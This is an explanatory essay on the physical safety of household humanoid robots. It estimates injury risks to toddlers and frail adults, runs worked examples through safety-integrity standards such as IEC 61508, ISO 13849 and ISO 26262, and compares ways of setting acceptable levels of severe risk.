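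Phonandroid's *Si vous vous faites renverser par un robot livreur* reports that a video supported the attendant's account to the police, in which the robot struck her again while she was on the ground. Starship said that its robot touched a pedestrian at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle, but the police report recorded no vehicle trying to enter at the time of the second strike. The company disputes liability, arguing that she contributed to the accident and that some of her health problems predate it, according to Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*. A jury may hear the case in early 2027. The suit also blames a remote operator, so a court could rule for the attendant without finding fault with the robot's software.

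Even if this claim fails, the mechanism is plausible. A 60 kg adult who falls from standing releases roughly 470 joules, nearly all of it from their own weight and height, so limiting the robot's force does not limit that energy. Workplace data also suggest that falls are unusually harmful. Falls, slips and trips made up 10.6% of robot-related injury claims but 29.5% of the cost (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026, *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*).

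### How often people are exposed

Calculating an injury rate requires dividing the number of injuries by the amount of exposure, but exposure data for robots are usually missing. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching official descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot". Layne thinks the search may have missed some deaths. The search covered only people at work, and 34 of the 41 deaths involved stationary robots.

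Nobody knows how many hours those robots ran. If 100,000 of them ran 4,000 hours a year for 26 years, the total would be 10.4 billion robot-hours, with about four deaths per billion. Half as many robots would double the rate. But many industrial robots work inside cages, and people are only occasionally close by. If a worker was within reach 1% of the time, the same deaths would amount to about 0.4 per million hours of exposure, which is a hundred times higher. The rate per hour of exposure is more relevant to the household robot, which will spend much of its time near people, but it depends on my invented figures for the total running hours and the share of time a worker was within reach.

 

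Other counts also lack robot-hours. Suresh and colleagues identified 1,076 claims in Ohio, and the yearly number fell by 51% over the two decades. Robots became more common, so the risk per robot probably fell too, but the size of the drop can't be calculated without robot-hours. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. NIOSH, the US workplace-safety institute, notes in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* that injury records have no standard codes for robots, which makes even the counts unreliable.

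The Ohio data show how unevenly harm is spread. Six claims for permanent total disability, 0.6% of all claims, accounted for 49% of the cost.

The manufacturer can do better by measuring exposure during home trials. Each robot could record how many minutes people in each age group spend within falling distance of it while it is moving. It should also record who is nearby when it stumbles. Families may reasonably object to a robot that logs where their children are, so the manufacturer may have to rely on volunteers, whose homes may be unusually tidy or well supervised.

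### Whether anyone can get out of the way

A falling robot or a swinging arm leaves people little time to react. In the pole calculation, the robot takes about 0.7 seconds to fall from a 10-degree lean to the toddler's head and about a second to reach the floor. An arm moving at one metre per second crosses 30 cm in 0.3 seconds.

An adult who is waiting for a signal takes about a quarter of a second to react to it. Someone taken by surprise often needs a second or more, and then still has to move. An adult who is watching the robot might therefore step clear if it falls, but one reading with their back to it probably would not. Hardly anyone could dodge an arm that starts swinging from close by. The earlier calculation gave an alert adult a 5% chance of failing to get clear, which is reasonable only for someone who is watching and has room to move.

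The robot's behaviour also affects how much warning people get. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot's intention can become clear too late, and that a robot that hesitates may be giving way, replanning or failing. A person who has seen it pause harmlessly many times has little reason to step back the next time it pauses.

A factory can keep children out and train its workers to stay outside the robot's reach, recognise abnormal movement and press the emergency stop. A rating based on such workers does not apply to a toddler, who may not understand that the robot is falling, cannot move away quickly and might run towards it. A parent can sometimes pull the child clear, but only if the parent is watching and within arm's reach.

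Training does not guarantee safety, even for workers. At least 24 of the 41 deaths that Layne found occurred during maintenance, which brings people within reach of the machine and which employers often assign to skilled staff.

### Rating the household robot

The manufacturer can now rate the main events. Each row of the table applies to the most vulnerable person who could plausibly be involved. The exposure ratings are provisional until the manufacturer has measurements from homes.

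| Event | Worst plausible outcome | Exposure | Chance of avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot topples onto a baby or toddler | Death from a head injury | High in homes with small children | Almost none |
| Arm strikes a toddler's head | Death, brain damage or loss of an eye | High in homes with small children | Almost none |
| Robot knocks over a frail adult | Death or lasting disability after the fall | High if the person lives there | Low |
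| Robot spills boiling water on a child | Death or permanent scarring | Medium, or close to zero if the robot cannot cook | Low |
| Robot hands a child a knife or medicine | Death | Low, since the object, the child and the mistake must coincide | Low unless an adult is watching |
| Robot bumps into an alert adult | Bruise, occasionally a bad fall | High | Moderate |

The manufacturer should not average these ratings over everyone in the home before using them to set a safety-integrity level, because the ratings for the many alert adults would outweigh those for the few babies. The first two rows justify the choice of severe event in the worked example. The third row deserves more attention than it usually gets, since a robot could meet every limit on contact force and still knock over a frail person.

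For the top row, the manufacturer can also estimate a rate. Suppose that one home in ten has a toddler who spends 40 minutes a day within falling distance of the working robot. Across 500 such homes, that is about 122,000 hours of exposure a year. At the rate assumed earlier, one fall per 100,000 robot-hours, the fleet would have about 1.2 falls a year with a toddler in range. If the toddler fails to get clear 90% of the time, and every failure is severe, that makes about 1.1 severe events a year.

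This estimate is well below the 17 a year that the test results allow, but its assumptions could easily be wrong. The true figure would be higher if toddlers cause some of the falls by climbing on the robot, and lower if most falls are slow or in the other direction. The manufacturer can check both with a weighted child dummy and a few hundred deliberate falls.

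## How safety-integrity levels treat rare severe harm

The ratings in the household robot's table describe the danger, but engineers cannot build to them directly. For machines, cars and industrial plants, engineers convert such ratings into a safety-integrity level for each safety function. A safety function is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as a protective stop or a speed limit near people. The level applies to a function, not the whole machine, so "SIL 3 robot" means little until the seller names the function.

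Three schemes cover most such equipment: IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, ISO 13849-1 for machinery and ISO 26262 for cars. Their committees did not have household humanoids in mind, but the manufacturer can still run its worst event, the robot toppling onto a toddler, through each of them. Suppose the protection is a controlled descent. When the robot starts to lose its balance, a controller separate from the learned policy folds its legs and sets it down slowly. (Whether engineers can make that work is another matter.)

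### IEC 61508: from a tolerable rate to a SIL

IEC 61508 can work entirely from numbers. The engineer

1. estimates how often the hazard would cause the harm if the safety function did not exist,
2. sets a tolerable rate for that harm,
3. divides the unprotected rate by the tolerable rate to get the required risk reduction, and
4. looks up the SIL that provides it.

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed once a year or less | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
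|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

At the assumed rate of one fall in 100,000 robot-hours, a robot that works 1,000 hours a year needs its controlled descent about once a century, so the middle column applies. In a home with a toddler, the child is within falling distance for 40 of the robot's 164 working minutes a day, or 24% of the time, and fails to get clear in 90% of falls. The unprotected rate is therefore

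1/100,000 × 0.24 × 0.90 ≈ 2.2 severe events per million robot-hours.

Suppose the manufacturer tolerates one such event in 100 million robot-hours, an illustrative figure. The descent must then cut the risk by a factor of about 220, so it may fail at most once in 220 falls, which puts it in SIL 2.

The required SIL depends on whose risk the engineer calculates. Only one home in ten has a toddler, so the average risk across all 5,000 homes is a tenth of the risk in homes with toddlers. If the engineer uses that average, reducing the risk by a factor of 22 is enough and the function needs only SIL 1, even though the danger to each toddler is the same.

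A speed limit that applies whenever someone is near the robot would operate many times a day, so the right-hand column would apply. Even SIL 3 allows up to one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or one every two years across the fleet's 5 million robot-hours a year. Such a failure removes the protection, but someone gets hurt only if the robot also moves dangerously before anyone notices the failure.

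### ISO 13849-1: from three ratings to a PL

Machine builders may choose between two standards, according to Lundteigen's (2026) university text *Machine Safety*. IEC 62061 is a machinery version of IEC 61508 and uses SILs. ISO 13849 is more familiar to many builders and uses performance levels (PLs) from a to e.

The engineer finds the required level by following a branching diagram with three criteria, each of which has only two values. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, lists the criteria in its guide *EN ISO 13849-1* as the severity of the injury, the frequency of exposure and the possibility of avoidance.

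| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare or brief exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent or long exposure | b | c |
| Irreversible injury or death, rare or brief exposure | c | d |
| Irreversible injury or death, frequent or long exposure | d | e |

Each level corresponds to a range of hourly rates of dangerous failure. According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, the term for this rate in the standard's 2023 edition is "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour".

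| PL | Dangerous failures per million hours | Closest SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | none |
| b | 3 to 10 | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3 |

For the toddler, the injury is irreversible and hardly possible to avoid. Exposure takes up 24% of the operating time, well above the 5% threshold for frequent exposure. The controlled descent therefore needs PL e, one step stricter than the SIL 2 from IEC 61508.

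The difference arises because the diagram leaves out how often the robot falls. The standard lets a manufacturer go down one level if the manufacturer can justify that the hazardous event is unlikely, and the lower level, PL d, would match SIL 2. But the usual justification is reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines, and household humanoids have hardly any history. The manufacturer should probably stay at PL e.

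The level also affects the design. A function with a single chain of sensor, controller and actuator can reach PL d at most. PL e requires two channels, so that no single component failure disables the protection.

Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, reached a similar result for a large robot that drives itself through orchards. Its protection needed PL d or e, which Bell calls very demanding requirements. The level depended on how much untrained people interacted with the robot, and everyone in the household robot's home is untrained.

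### ISO 26262: from three ratings to an ASIL

Car engineers rate severity from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C1 to C3. These ratings together determine an automotive safety-integrity level, from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D. Below ASIL A is "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. S3, the worst severity, covers injuries that people may not survive. The levels for S3 are as follows.

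| Exposure to the situation | C1: at least 99% of people can avoid harm | C2: 90% to 99% can | C3: fewer than 90% can |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: less than once a year for most drivers | QM | QM | A |
| E2: a few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | QM | A | B |
| E3: monthly or more, or 1% to 10% of driving time | A | B | C |
| E4: almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | B | C | D |

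Each step down in severity lowers the result by one level.

A higher ASIL mainly means a more rigorous development process. The standard also sets targets for random hardware failures of fewer than one per 100 million hours for ASIL D and fewer than one per 10 million hours for ASIL C. It recommends the ASIL C figure for ASIL B and has no target for ASIL A.

If the car standard applied to the household robot, toppling onto a toddler would rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If the engineer averaged exposure over every home, a toddler would be within range for only 2.4% of the fleet's working time, which would lower the exposure rating to E3 and the level to ASIL C. As with the SIL, averaging would loosen the manufacturer's requirements and leave toddlers less protected.

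### The aircraft rule

Aviation authorities link the severity of a failure's effect directly to a probability.

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. In explaining the European rules, the training company Sassofia (2024) equates the rules' term "extremely improbable" with a limit of one in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes how this figure was derived. The aim was less than one fatal accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause such an accident, dividing that limit among them allows each to occur at most once in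 a billion hours.

Aviation guidance adds a second requirement to the probability limit. Under FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US aviation regulator, engineers had to assume that any single element could fail during a flight "regardless of its probability", and the aircraft still had to land safely. The current guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), refers to a "no-single-failure requirement" and extends it to structural parts inside systems. Even an engineer who can prove that a bolt will break only once in a trillion hours has to design for that failure.

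No law applies the aircraft rule to household robots, but it is still a useful test. One learned policy moves every joint of the robot. If a single bad output can topple the robot onto a toddler and nothing else intervenes, the design fails the test, however good its record is.

The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment, such as escape slides, from its probability requirements because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probability of failure. Instead it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Homes also vary too much for anyone to list every scenario, so for some of the robot's hazards it may be more honest to require a design feature than to calculate a rate.

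### How severity and rarity count

In each scheme, the severity of the outcome determines how rare the dangerous failure must be. An engineer rating a car's brake controller assumes that it has failed and rates what would follow, and the resulting ASIL limits how often it may fail. The controller therefore needs an ASIL even if it hardly ever fails. By the same reasoning, the household manufacturer could not leave out the controlled descent on the grounds that each robot would fall only about once a century.

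An example matrix in IEC 61508 shows how severity affects whether a risk is tolerable when likelihood stays the same. If an event that happens between once in 100,000 and once in a million years can cause only minor injuries, the risk is acceptable as it stands. If the event would kill one person, the risk is tolerable only where reducing it further would cost more than the improvement is worth. If it would kill several, the operator must reduce the risk unless that is impracticable or the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

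Rare situations do earn relief, and ISO 26262 is the clearest case. Suppose that the robot holds a sharp knife with an unsupervised toddler in reach about once every two years in a typical home. Handing over the knife could kill the child, who could do little to avoid it, so the rating is S3 and C3. But the exposure is only E1, and the result is ASIL A. If the same situation arose every day, the result would be ASIL D. (The chance that the policy makes the mistake has no part in this rating, which covers only how often the child, the robot and the knife come together.)

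The relief is reasonable for hardware faults. The daily situation occurs 730 times as often as the one that arises every two years, so a fault can be several hundred times more likely each time the rare situation arises and still cause no more harm over a year. A worn motor is also no more likely to fail because the robot is holding a knife.

A large fleet still encounters rare situations often. With 5,000 robots, the knife situation arises 2,500 times a year, and with a million robots, 500,000 times. If one in 1,000 ended in a severe event, the smaller fleet would have 2.5 severe events a year and the larger 500. Car engineers can fairly reply that ISO 26262 has always applied to models that sell in the millions. The standard forbids them to consider how many vehicles carry a device when they rate exposure. This stops the maker of an uncommon option from claiming that hardly anyone is exposed,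 but it also keeps the integrity level from rising as the fleet grows. A manufacturer that cares about the yearly number of deaths needs a separate limit for it.

The relief is much harder to defend for a learned policy, whatever the size of the fleet. A policy has usually had the least training in the rarest situations, so the chance of a mistake may rise as exposure falls. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 occurrences of the daily situation and once in every ten occurrences of the rare one. There would be about 0.04 dangerous mistakes per home each year from the daily situation (365 × 1/10,000) and 0.05 from the rare one (0.5 × 1/10). The rare situation would be slightly more dangerous, yet its rating would be three levels lower.

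The error rates in that calculation are invented, but a high rate in the rare situation is plausible, because the robot arm in the *HazardArena* experiments often followed an instruction to hand the mannequin baby something dangerous.

Rare situations also add up. If a home contains 200 different dangerous situations that each arise every two years, each would qualify for E1 on its own, but the robot would meet one of them about twice a week. ISO 26262 warns engineers not to lower the ASIL by dividing situations too finely, but it is hard to say what counts as too fine in a home.

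### Random and systematic failures

The hourly rates in these schemes cover random hardware failures, such as a worn gearbox. Engineers can calculate these rates because manufacturers record how long relays, sensors and chips last. A single-channel function that fails dangerously once in 100 years of operation (876,000 hours) on average has a rate of about 1.1 failures per million hours, which is PL c. Adding a second channel, with self-checks that catch 99% of dangerous failures, can lower the rate to about 0.025 per million hours, which is PL e.

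Better components do not prevent systematic failures, such as a flaw that every copy of a learned policy shares. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, explains that only changing the design, or something similar such as an operating procedure, can eliminate these failures. India has adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). All software failures are systematic because software does not wear out, so a component's average lifetime does not help predict them.

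The schemes therefore deal with systematic failures through a rigorous development process. Engineers write down what the function must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, review the design and test the result. Higher levels call for stricter methods. ISO 26262, for instance, highly recommends partly formalised design models for ASIL C and D, while less formal descriptions are enough for lower levels. This approach rests on the plausible assumption that a careful process leaves fewer mistakes, but nobody can convert that assumption into a failure rate with much confidence.

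Hardware failures probably cause only a minority of the household robot's falls. If the sensors, computers and motors that keep it upright together meet SIL 3, their random failures would cause at most one fall every two years across the fleet. At the assumed rate, the fleet has 50 falls a year, so at least 99% of them would have other causes, such as a policy that handles a loose rug badly. More reliable components would therefore hardly reduce the number of falls.

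### Why a learned policy does not fit the process

A rigorous process checks the product against a specification, but a learned policy has none. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the choice of training data takes the specification's place in machine learning. An engineer can trace the code for a protective stop to a requirement, such as stopping within 0.2 seconds, but nobody can trace a robot's way of stepping around a child to one part of the training data.

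The report describes two further difficulties. In ordinary software, engineers usually design the protections against different hazards not to interfere with each other, and test each one separately. If they add training examples to make a learned robot more careful around stairs, the resulting change in its parameters may also affect how it moves near a crib. Every fix therefore casts some doubt on earlier test results.

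Testing methods based on the structure of the code are also much less useful for neural networks. For the most critical software, engineers often have to run tests that exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition can change the outcome. But the program that runs a neural network is mostly multiplications and additions, with few decisions. A handful of camera images may execute nearly all of it, which provides almost no evidence about how the network will handle other images.

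Learning from experience may not solve this, because as a developer feeds more observations into a model, the common ones can crowd out the extreme but critical ones. Training on millions of hours of successful laundry from a fleet could improve a policy on average but leave it no better, or even worse, at responding when a toddler grabs the robot's leg.

### Standards that try to fill the gap

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that a car causes when nothing in it has failed, which ISO 26262 leaves out. For example, a camera that works as designed may still miss a pedestrian against low sun. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, change the design or restrict its use, and then search for dangerous scenarios they do not yet know about. This approach suits a learned policy much better than a component failure rate does. But ISO 21448 gives no universal figure for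 when the search may stop, so the developer has to set a target and defend it.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both car standards to AI. It adds a way to reason about the causes of AI errors, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on data, testing and monitoring after release. It acknowledges that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not yet possible, because AI has so many uses and changes so fast. Instead, the developer builds a project-specific argument that the AI parts are safe enough. That seems a fair reflection of the state of knowledge, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the judgment of whoever assesses the argument.

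ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies to any industry. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that needs additional methods, but for which such methods can be found.
- Class III covers AI for which no known methods are sufficient.

Deep-learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III.

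The report also grades how the AI is used. At level A the AI runs inside a safety function, and at level B engineers use it only to develop one. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function. Existing standards are enough for every class at level D. According to the report, no adequate methods were known in 2024 for Class III at any other level.

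The household robot's policy probably belongs at level C, because its choices determine how often the robot starts to fall, though it does not run the controlled descent. Even at level C, the report's example scheme allows learning only during development. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's home would qualify only at level D, which is hard to reach for a policy that also moves the legs.

TR 5469 offers only guidance, but binding requirements may follow in a technical specification, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

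A third edition of IEC 61508 is also in preparation, and voting on its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. That part has a separate annex on "data driven systems", but the annex may have little to do with learned models, because the 2010 edition used the phrase for software configured by tables of data. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

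### Standards for humanoids

A machine builder usually first looks for a standard for its type of machine, and falls back on general ones if there is none. No such standard exists for walking humanoids. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards leave out self-balancing industrial robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply in industry.

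ISO 25785-1 should close that gap by covering robots that need active control to stay upright and could fall if they lose power. According to ZDNet Korea, the project won approval in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and publication is planned for about May 2028. ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics*, lists it as a committee draft.

The household manufacturer cannot wait for the draft to be published, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The entry refers makers of household robots to ISO 13482, the service-robot standard, whose current edition dates from 2014. Consultation on a revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), closed in November 2024, but the new edition was still unpublished in spring 2026. So the rules for a humanoid in a warehouse may well be more specific than those for one in a home.

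China has moved faster. According to Sina, the country's market regulator announced its first six national standards for humanoid robots on 15 October 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements for the robot's body, its system architecture and functions such as perception and decision-making, and the sixth standardises simulated testing. Common tests would make robots easier to compare, but the announcement mentions neither safety-integrity levels nor a limit on severe events.

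The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and, according to Lundteigen, includes rules on autonomous machines and the safe use of AI. Such regulations set general duties and leave the details to standards, so the shortage of standards for humanoids will matter in the EU too.

### Levels for the functions around the policy

Defenders of the existing schemes can reasonably reply that the policy does not need a safety-integrity level if separate safety functions keep people safe when it makes a mistake. Both TR 5469 and TS 22440 cover this use of conventional equipment to guard a machine that AI controls. Agility's Digit 5 takes the same approach, with a separate safety controller. A speed limiter, for example, has a clear specification and ordinary components, and it works the same way however good or bad the policy is.

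In the worked example, falls onto toddlers would cause about 1.1 severe events a year across the fleet without protection. A controlled descent that fails once in 220 falls would reduce this to about 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. The manufacturer can make this claim without understanding how the policy works internally.

The manufacturer still needs evidence of how often the policy makes the robot fall, though much less than if the policy were the only safeguard. The safety-integrity level (SIL) is a property of the protective descent alone. If an update made falls ten times as common, the same descent would leave ten times as many severe events, and its SIL would be unchanged.

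The reply is weaker when the safety function has to recognise people. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light and must detect anyone who approaches. It assumes that a high-performance detector has a 99% chance of detecting a person in each of two zones around the robot, and that an ordinary one has a 70% chance in the nearer zone and 40% in the farther one. A 1% chance of failing when needed meets only SIL 1, and a 30% chance is too high for any SIL.

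If the better detector had two independent chances to detect someone, it would miss one person in 10,000. The chances may not be independent, since a detector that overlooks a crawling baby at seven metres could overlook it at three metres for the same reason. If the detector is itself a learned model, the safety function also lacks a specification.

Bell partly avoided this by making people easier to detect. The most robust detector in the thesis used laser reflections from high-visibility vests and missed nobody wearing one within four metres. That may be practical in an orchard, but parents are unlikely to put a reflective vest on a baby every time a home robot does the laundry.

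Conventional safety functions can measure almost nothing relevant to some severe events. A force or speed limit can make a blow from the robot's arm less harmful, but the forces and speeds are much the same whether the robot hands a toddler a spoon or a knife. To prevent the robot from handing over a knife, the manufacturer has to rely on evidence about the learned policy or make sure the robot cannot get hold of knives.

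## Setting the level of severe risk that is acceptable

The controlled descent needed SIL 2 because the example assumed that the manufacturer would tolerate one severe event in 100 million robot-hours. If it tolerated ten times as many, SIL 1 would be enough, and if it tolerated only a tenth as many, the descent would need SIL 3. The manufacturer still has to choose its own figure and defend it.

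Engineering alone cannot determine how much severe risk is acceptable. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) defines safety at Waymo as the absence of unreasonable risk, and adds that this requires public consensus on what risk is acceptable. There is no such consensus on household robots. But officials have had to set limits for chemical plants, nuclear power and driverless cars, and the manufacturer can use some of their reasoning.

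### Adding up expected harm

The most direct rule is to release the robot if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harm. Suppose each household values the robot's help at $2,000 a year more than it pays, or $10 million a year across the fleet. US transport officials count each death as a $14.2 million loss. At that figure, and ignoring bruises, the benefits are larger as long as the fleet causes fewer than about 0.7 deaths a year, or about 1.4 per 10 million robot-hours.

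The case for this rule is that it counts every death equally and directs money to where it will prevent the most deaths. A manufacturer that spends millions on a hazard that hardly ever kills anyone has less left for a worse one.

The total ignores who bears the risk. If 0.7 deaths a year are spread evenly over the 15,000 people in the fleet's homes, each person's annual risk of death is about 1 in 21,000. If the 500 toddlers bear all of it, each toddler's annual risk is about 1 in 700, though the total is the same. Hardly any parent would accept that risk in exchange for help with the laundry. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 guide to how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes decisions, raises a similar objection, that a rule which only balances costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk.

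### Why a five-by-five matrix misleads

Many companies use a risk matrix instead of the sum. They score each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores, and deal with the highest-scoring risks first.

| Event | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot kills someone | 1 (rare) | 5 (death) | 5 |
| Robot causes a minor injury | 3 (occasional) | 2 (minor) | 6 |

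The minor injury gets a higher score than the death, even though deaths may do more harm in total. Suppose that "rare" means once in 10 million robot-hours and "occasional" means once in 100,000. The fleet would then cause 0.5 deaths and 50 minor injuries a year. If each minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death, the injuries are equivalent to 0.15 deaths, so the deaths do more than three times as much harm.

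This happens because the scores are ranks, not quantities. In this example, going from 1 to 3 on the likelihood scale means a hundredfold increase in likelihood, not a tripling. If every step on both scales represented a factor of ten, the engineers should add the scores instead of multiplying them, because multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms. The death would then score 6 and the minor injury 5, which is the right order.

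*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls such a reversal risk inversion and illustrates it with an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. Cox's critique of risk matrices is especially relevant to robots because a matrix can rank hazards worse than chance would when the severe ones are mostly rare and the frequent ones mostly mild. Also, if the lowest frequency category, "rare", has no lower limit, a death once in 10 million robot-hours and a death once in 10 billion both score 5.

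The manufacturer could still use a risk matrix to sort a long list of minor injuries quickly, provided it removes every event that could plausibly kill someone and estimates a rate for each of those events.

### A ceiling on each person's risk

Instead of adding up harm, the manufacturer could limit the risk to any one person. HSE has guidelines of this kind for the yearly risk of death. To convert them into rates for the worked example, multiply the yearly risk by the 15,000 people and divide by the 5 million robot-hours:

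1/1,000,000 × 15,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 3 severe events per billion robot-hours.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE's boundary means | Rate in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Above this, unacceptable for nearly all workers | 3 per million robot-hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | Above this, unacceptable for the public | 3 per 10 million robot-hours |
| 1 in a million | Below this, broadly acceptable for anyone | 3 per billion robot-hours |

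After the test year, the upper bound on the rate of severe events was 3.4 per million robot-hours, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 880. So the tests have not yet ruled out a risk that HSE would reject even for workers.

The argument for a ceiling is that fairness entitles each person to some protection, whatever other people gain from the robot. But the conversion in the table assumes that everyone in the fleet's homes bears the same risk. If only the 500 toddlers are at risk, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for each of them allows 0.05 deaths a year, or one per 100 million robot-hours. That is 30 times stricter than the rate in the table, so averaging the risk over everyone loosens this requirement, as it did the safety-integrity levels.

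HSE itself objects to ceilings because officials often apply them to worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality, which overstates the risk and can make safety needlessly expensive. A ceiling also does not depend on how many people are at risk. A million robots would have 3 million people living around them, and if each person faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, about 300 of them would die every year.

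The limit of 1 in 10,000 is too generous for a household robot. HSE set it for risks imposed on the public "in the wider interest of society", and derived its limits from activities that are especially hard to control. It also says that the limits rarely matter in practice. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, averaged over the whole population. People still worried about gas, partly because some landlords put their tenants in danger by skipping cheap safety checks. A robot at the 1 in 10,000 limit would be 150 times as dangerous as gas was, and it is hard to see why people would accept that.

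### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

Between the broadly acceptable and unacceptable levels, HSE tolerates a risk only if the company responsible has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, reduces this to asking what more the company could do and why it has not done it. The company can reject a measure as too expensive only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

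Suppose a better balance system would cost $6,000 per robot, or $30 million for the fleet, and would prevent 0.2 deaths a year. Over a five-year working life it would prevent one death, valued at $14.2 million. The cost is 2.1 times the benefit, so the system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under HSE's approach, the manufacturer might still have to install it, because a safety measure can be rejected only if its ratio of cost to benefit is above a threshold. The threshold is at least 1 and can rise as the risk approaches the intolerable level, with a suggested maximum of 10. Inspectors may also raise it where there are many children or elderly people.

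This rule works well for risks that nobody can eliminate, because a manufacturer that meets its ceiling must still install the next good protective measure. But the rule is vague. HSE admits that it is unclear how the ratio should change with risk, and because the balance system costs 2.1 times its benefit, the choice of ratio decides whether the manufacturer has to buy it. HSE also expects companies to start from established good practice, and hardly any exists for household humanoids. Finally, a company could do everything practicable and still have a robot that is too dangerous to sell, which is why HSE combines the rule with a ceiling.

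The guide is old, but HSE said in June 2025 that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

### Doing no worse than people do now

Car companies often prefer to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains the usual criterion, positive risk balance, which requires a self-driving car to be safer than a human-driven one, typically measured by deaths. This criterion is easy to explain and hard to dispute at first, because people who already accept the risk of human drivers should welcome a safer replacement.

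It is difficult to choose which human drivers to compare a self-driving car with. An average crash rate includes drunk drivers, so a car that only matches it is more dangerous than a sober, careful driver. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles therefore directs manufacturers to consider "competently and carefully driven" vehicles where data exist. For some tests, according to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo also uses a demanding comparison, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. The comparison also depends on the roads and on the transport that the car replaces. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that if robotaxis attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, road deaths could rise even if the robotaxis are as safe as human drivers.

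For a household robot, the obvious comparison is with the person who does the chores now. The manufacturer would need to know how often people doing housework kill or permanently injure someone else, for example by tripping over a toddler while carrying a laundry basket. There seem to be no statistics on this. Very roughly, suppose that 130 million US households each do two hours of chores a day and that these chores kill 100 bystanders a year, or about one per billion hours of housework. The 100 is a guess, but even if the true number were ten times higher, the benchmark would be one death per 100 million hours.

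An hourly comparison also makes a slow robot look safer than it is. If a robot takes five hours to do laundry that a person finishes in one, and both cause severe harm at the same hourly rate, the robot is five times as dangerous per load. If the robot irons shirts that nobody ironed before, it replaces no human risk, so all of its risk is additional.

Other benchmarks make sense for some owners. Someone who cannot get out of bed alone might compare the robot with a paid carer, or with no help at all. Standards won't settle which benchmark to use. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) notes that the European rules and standards for robots mainly help assess whether a product conforms, and do not provide criteria for comparing robotic systems.

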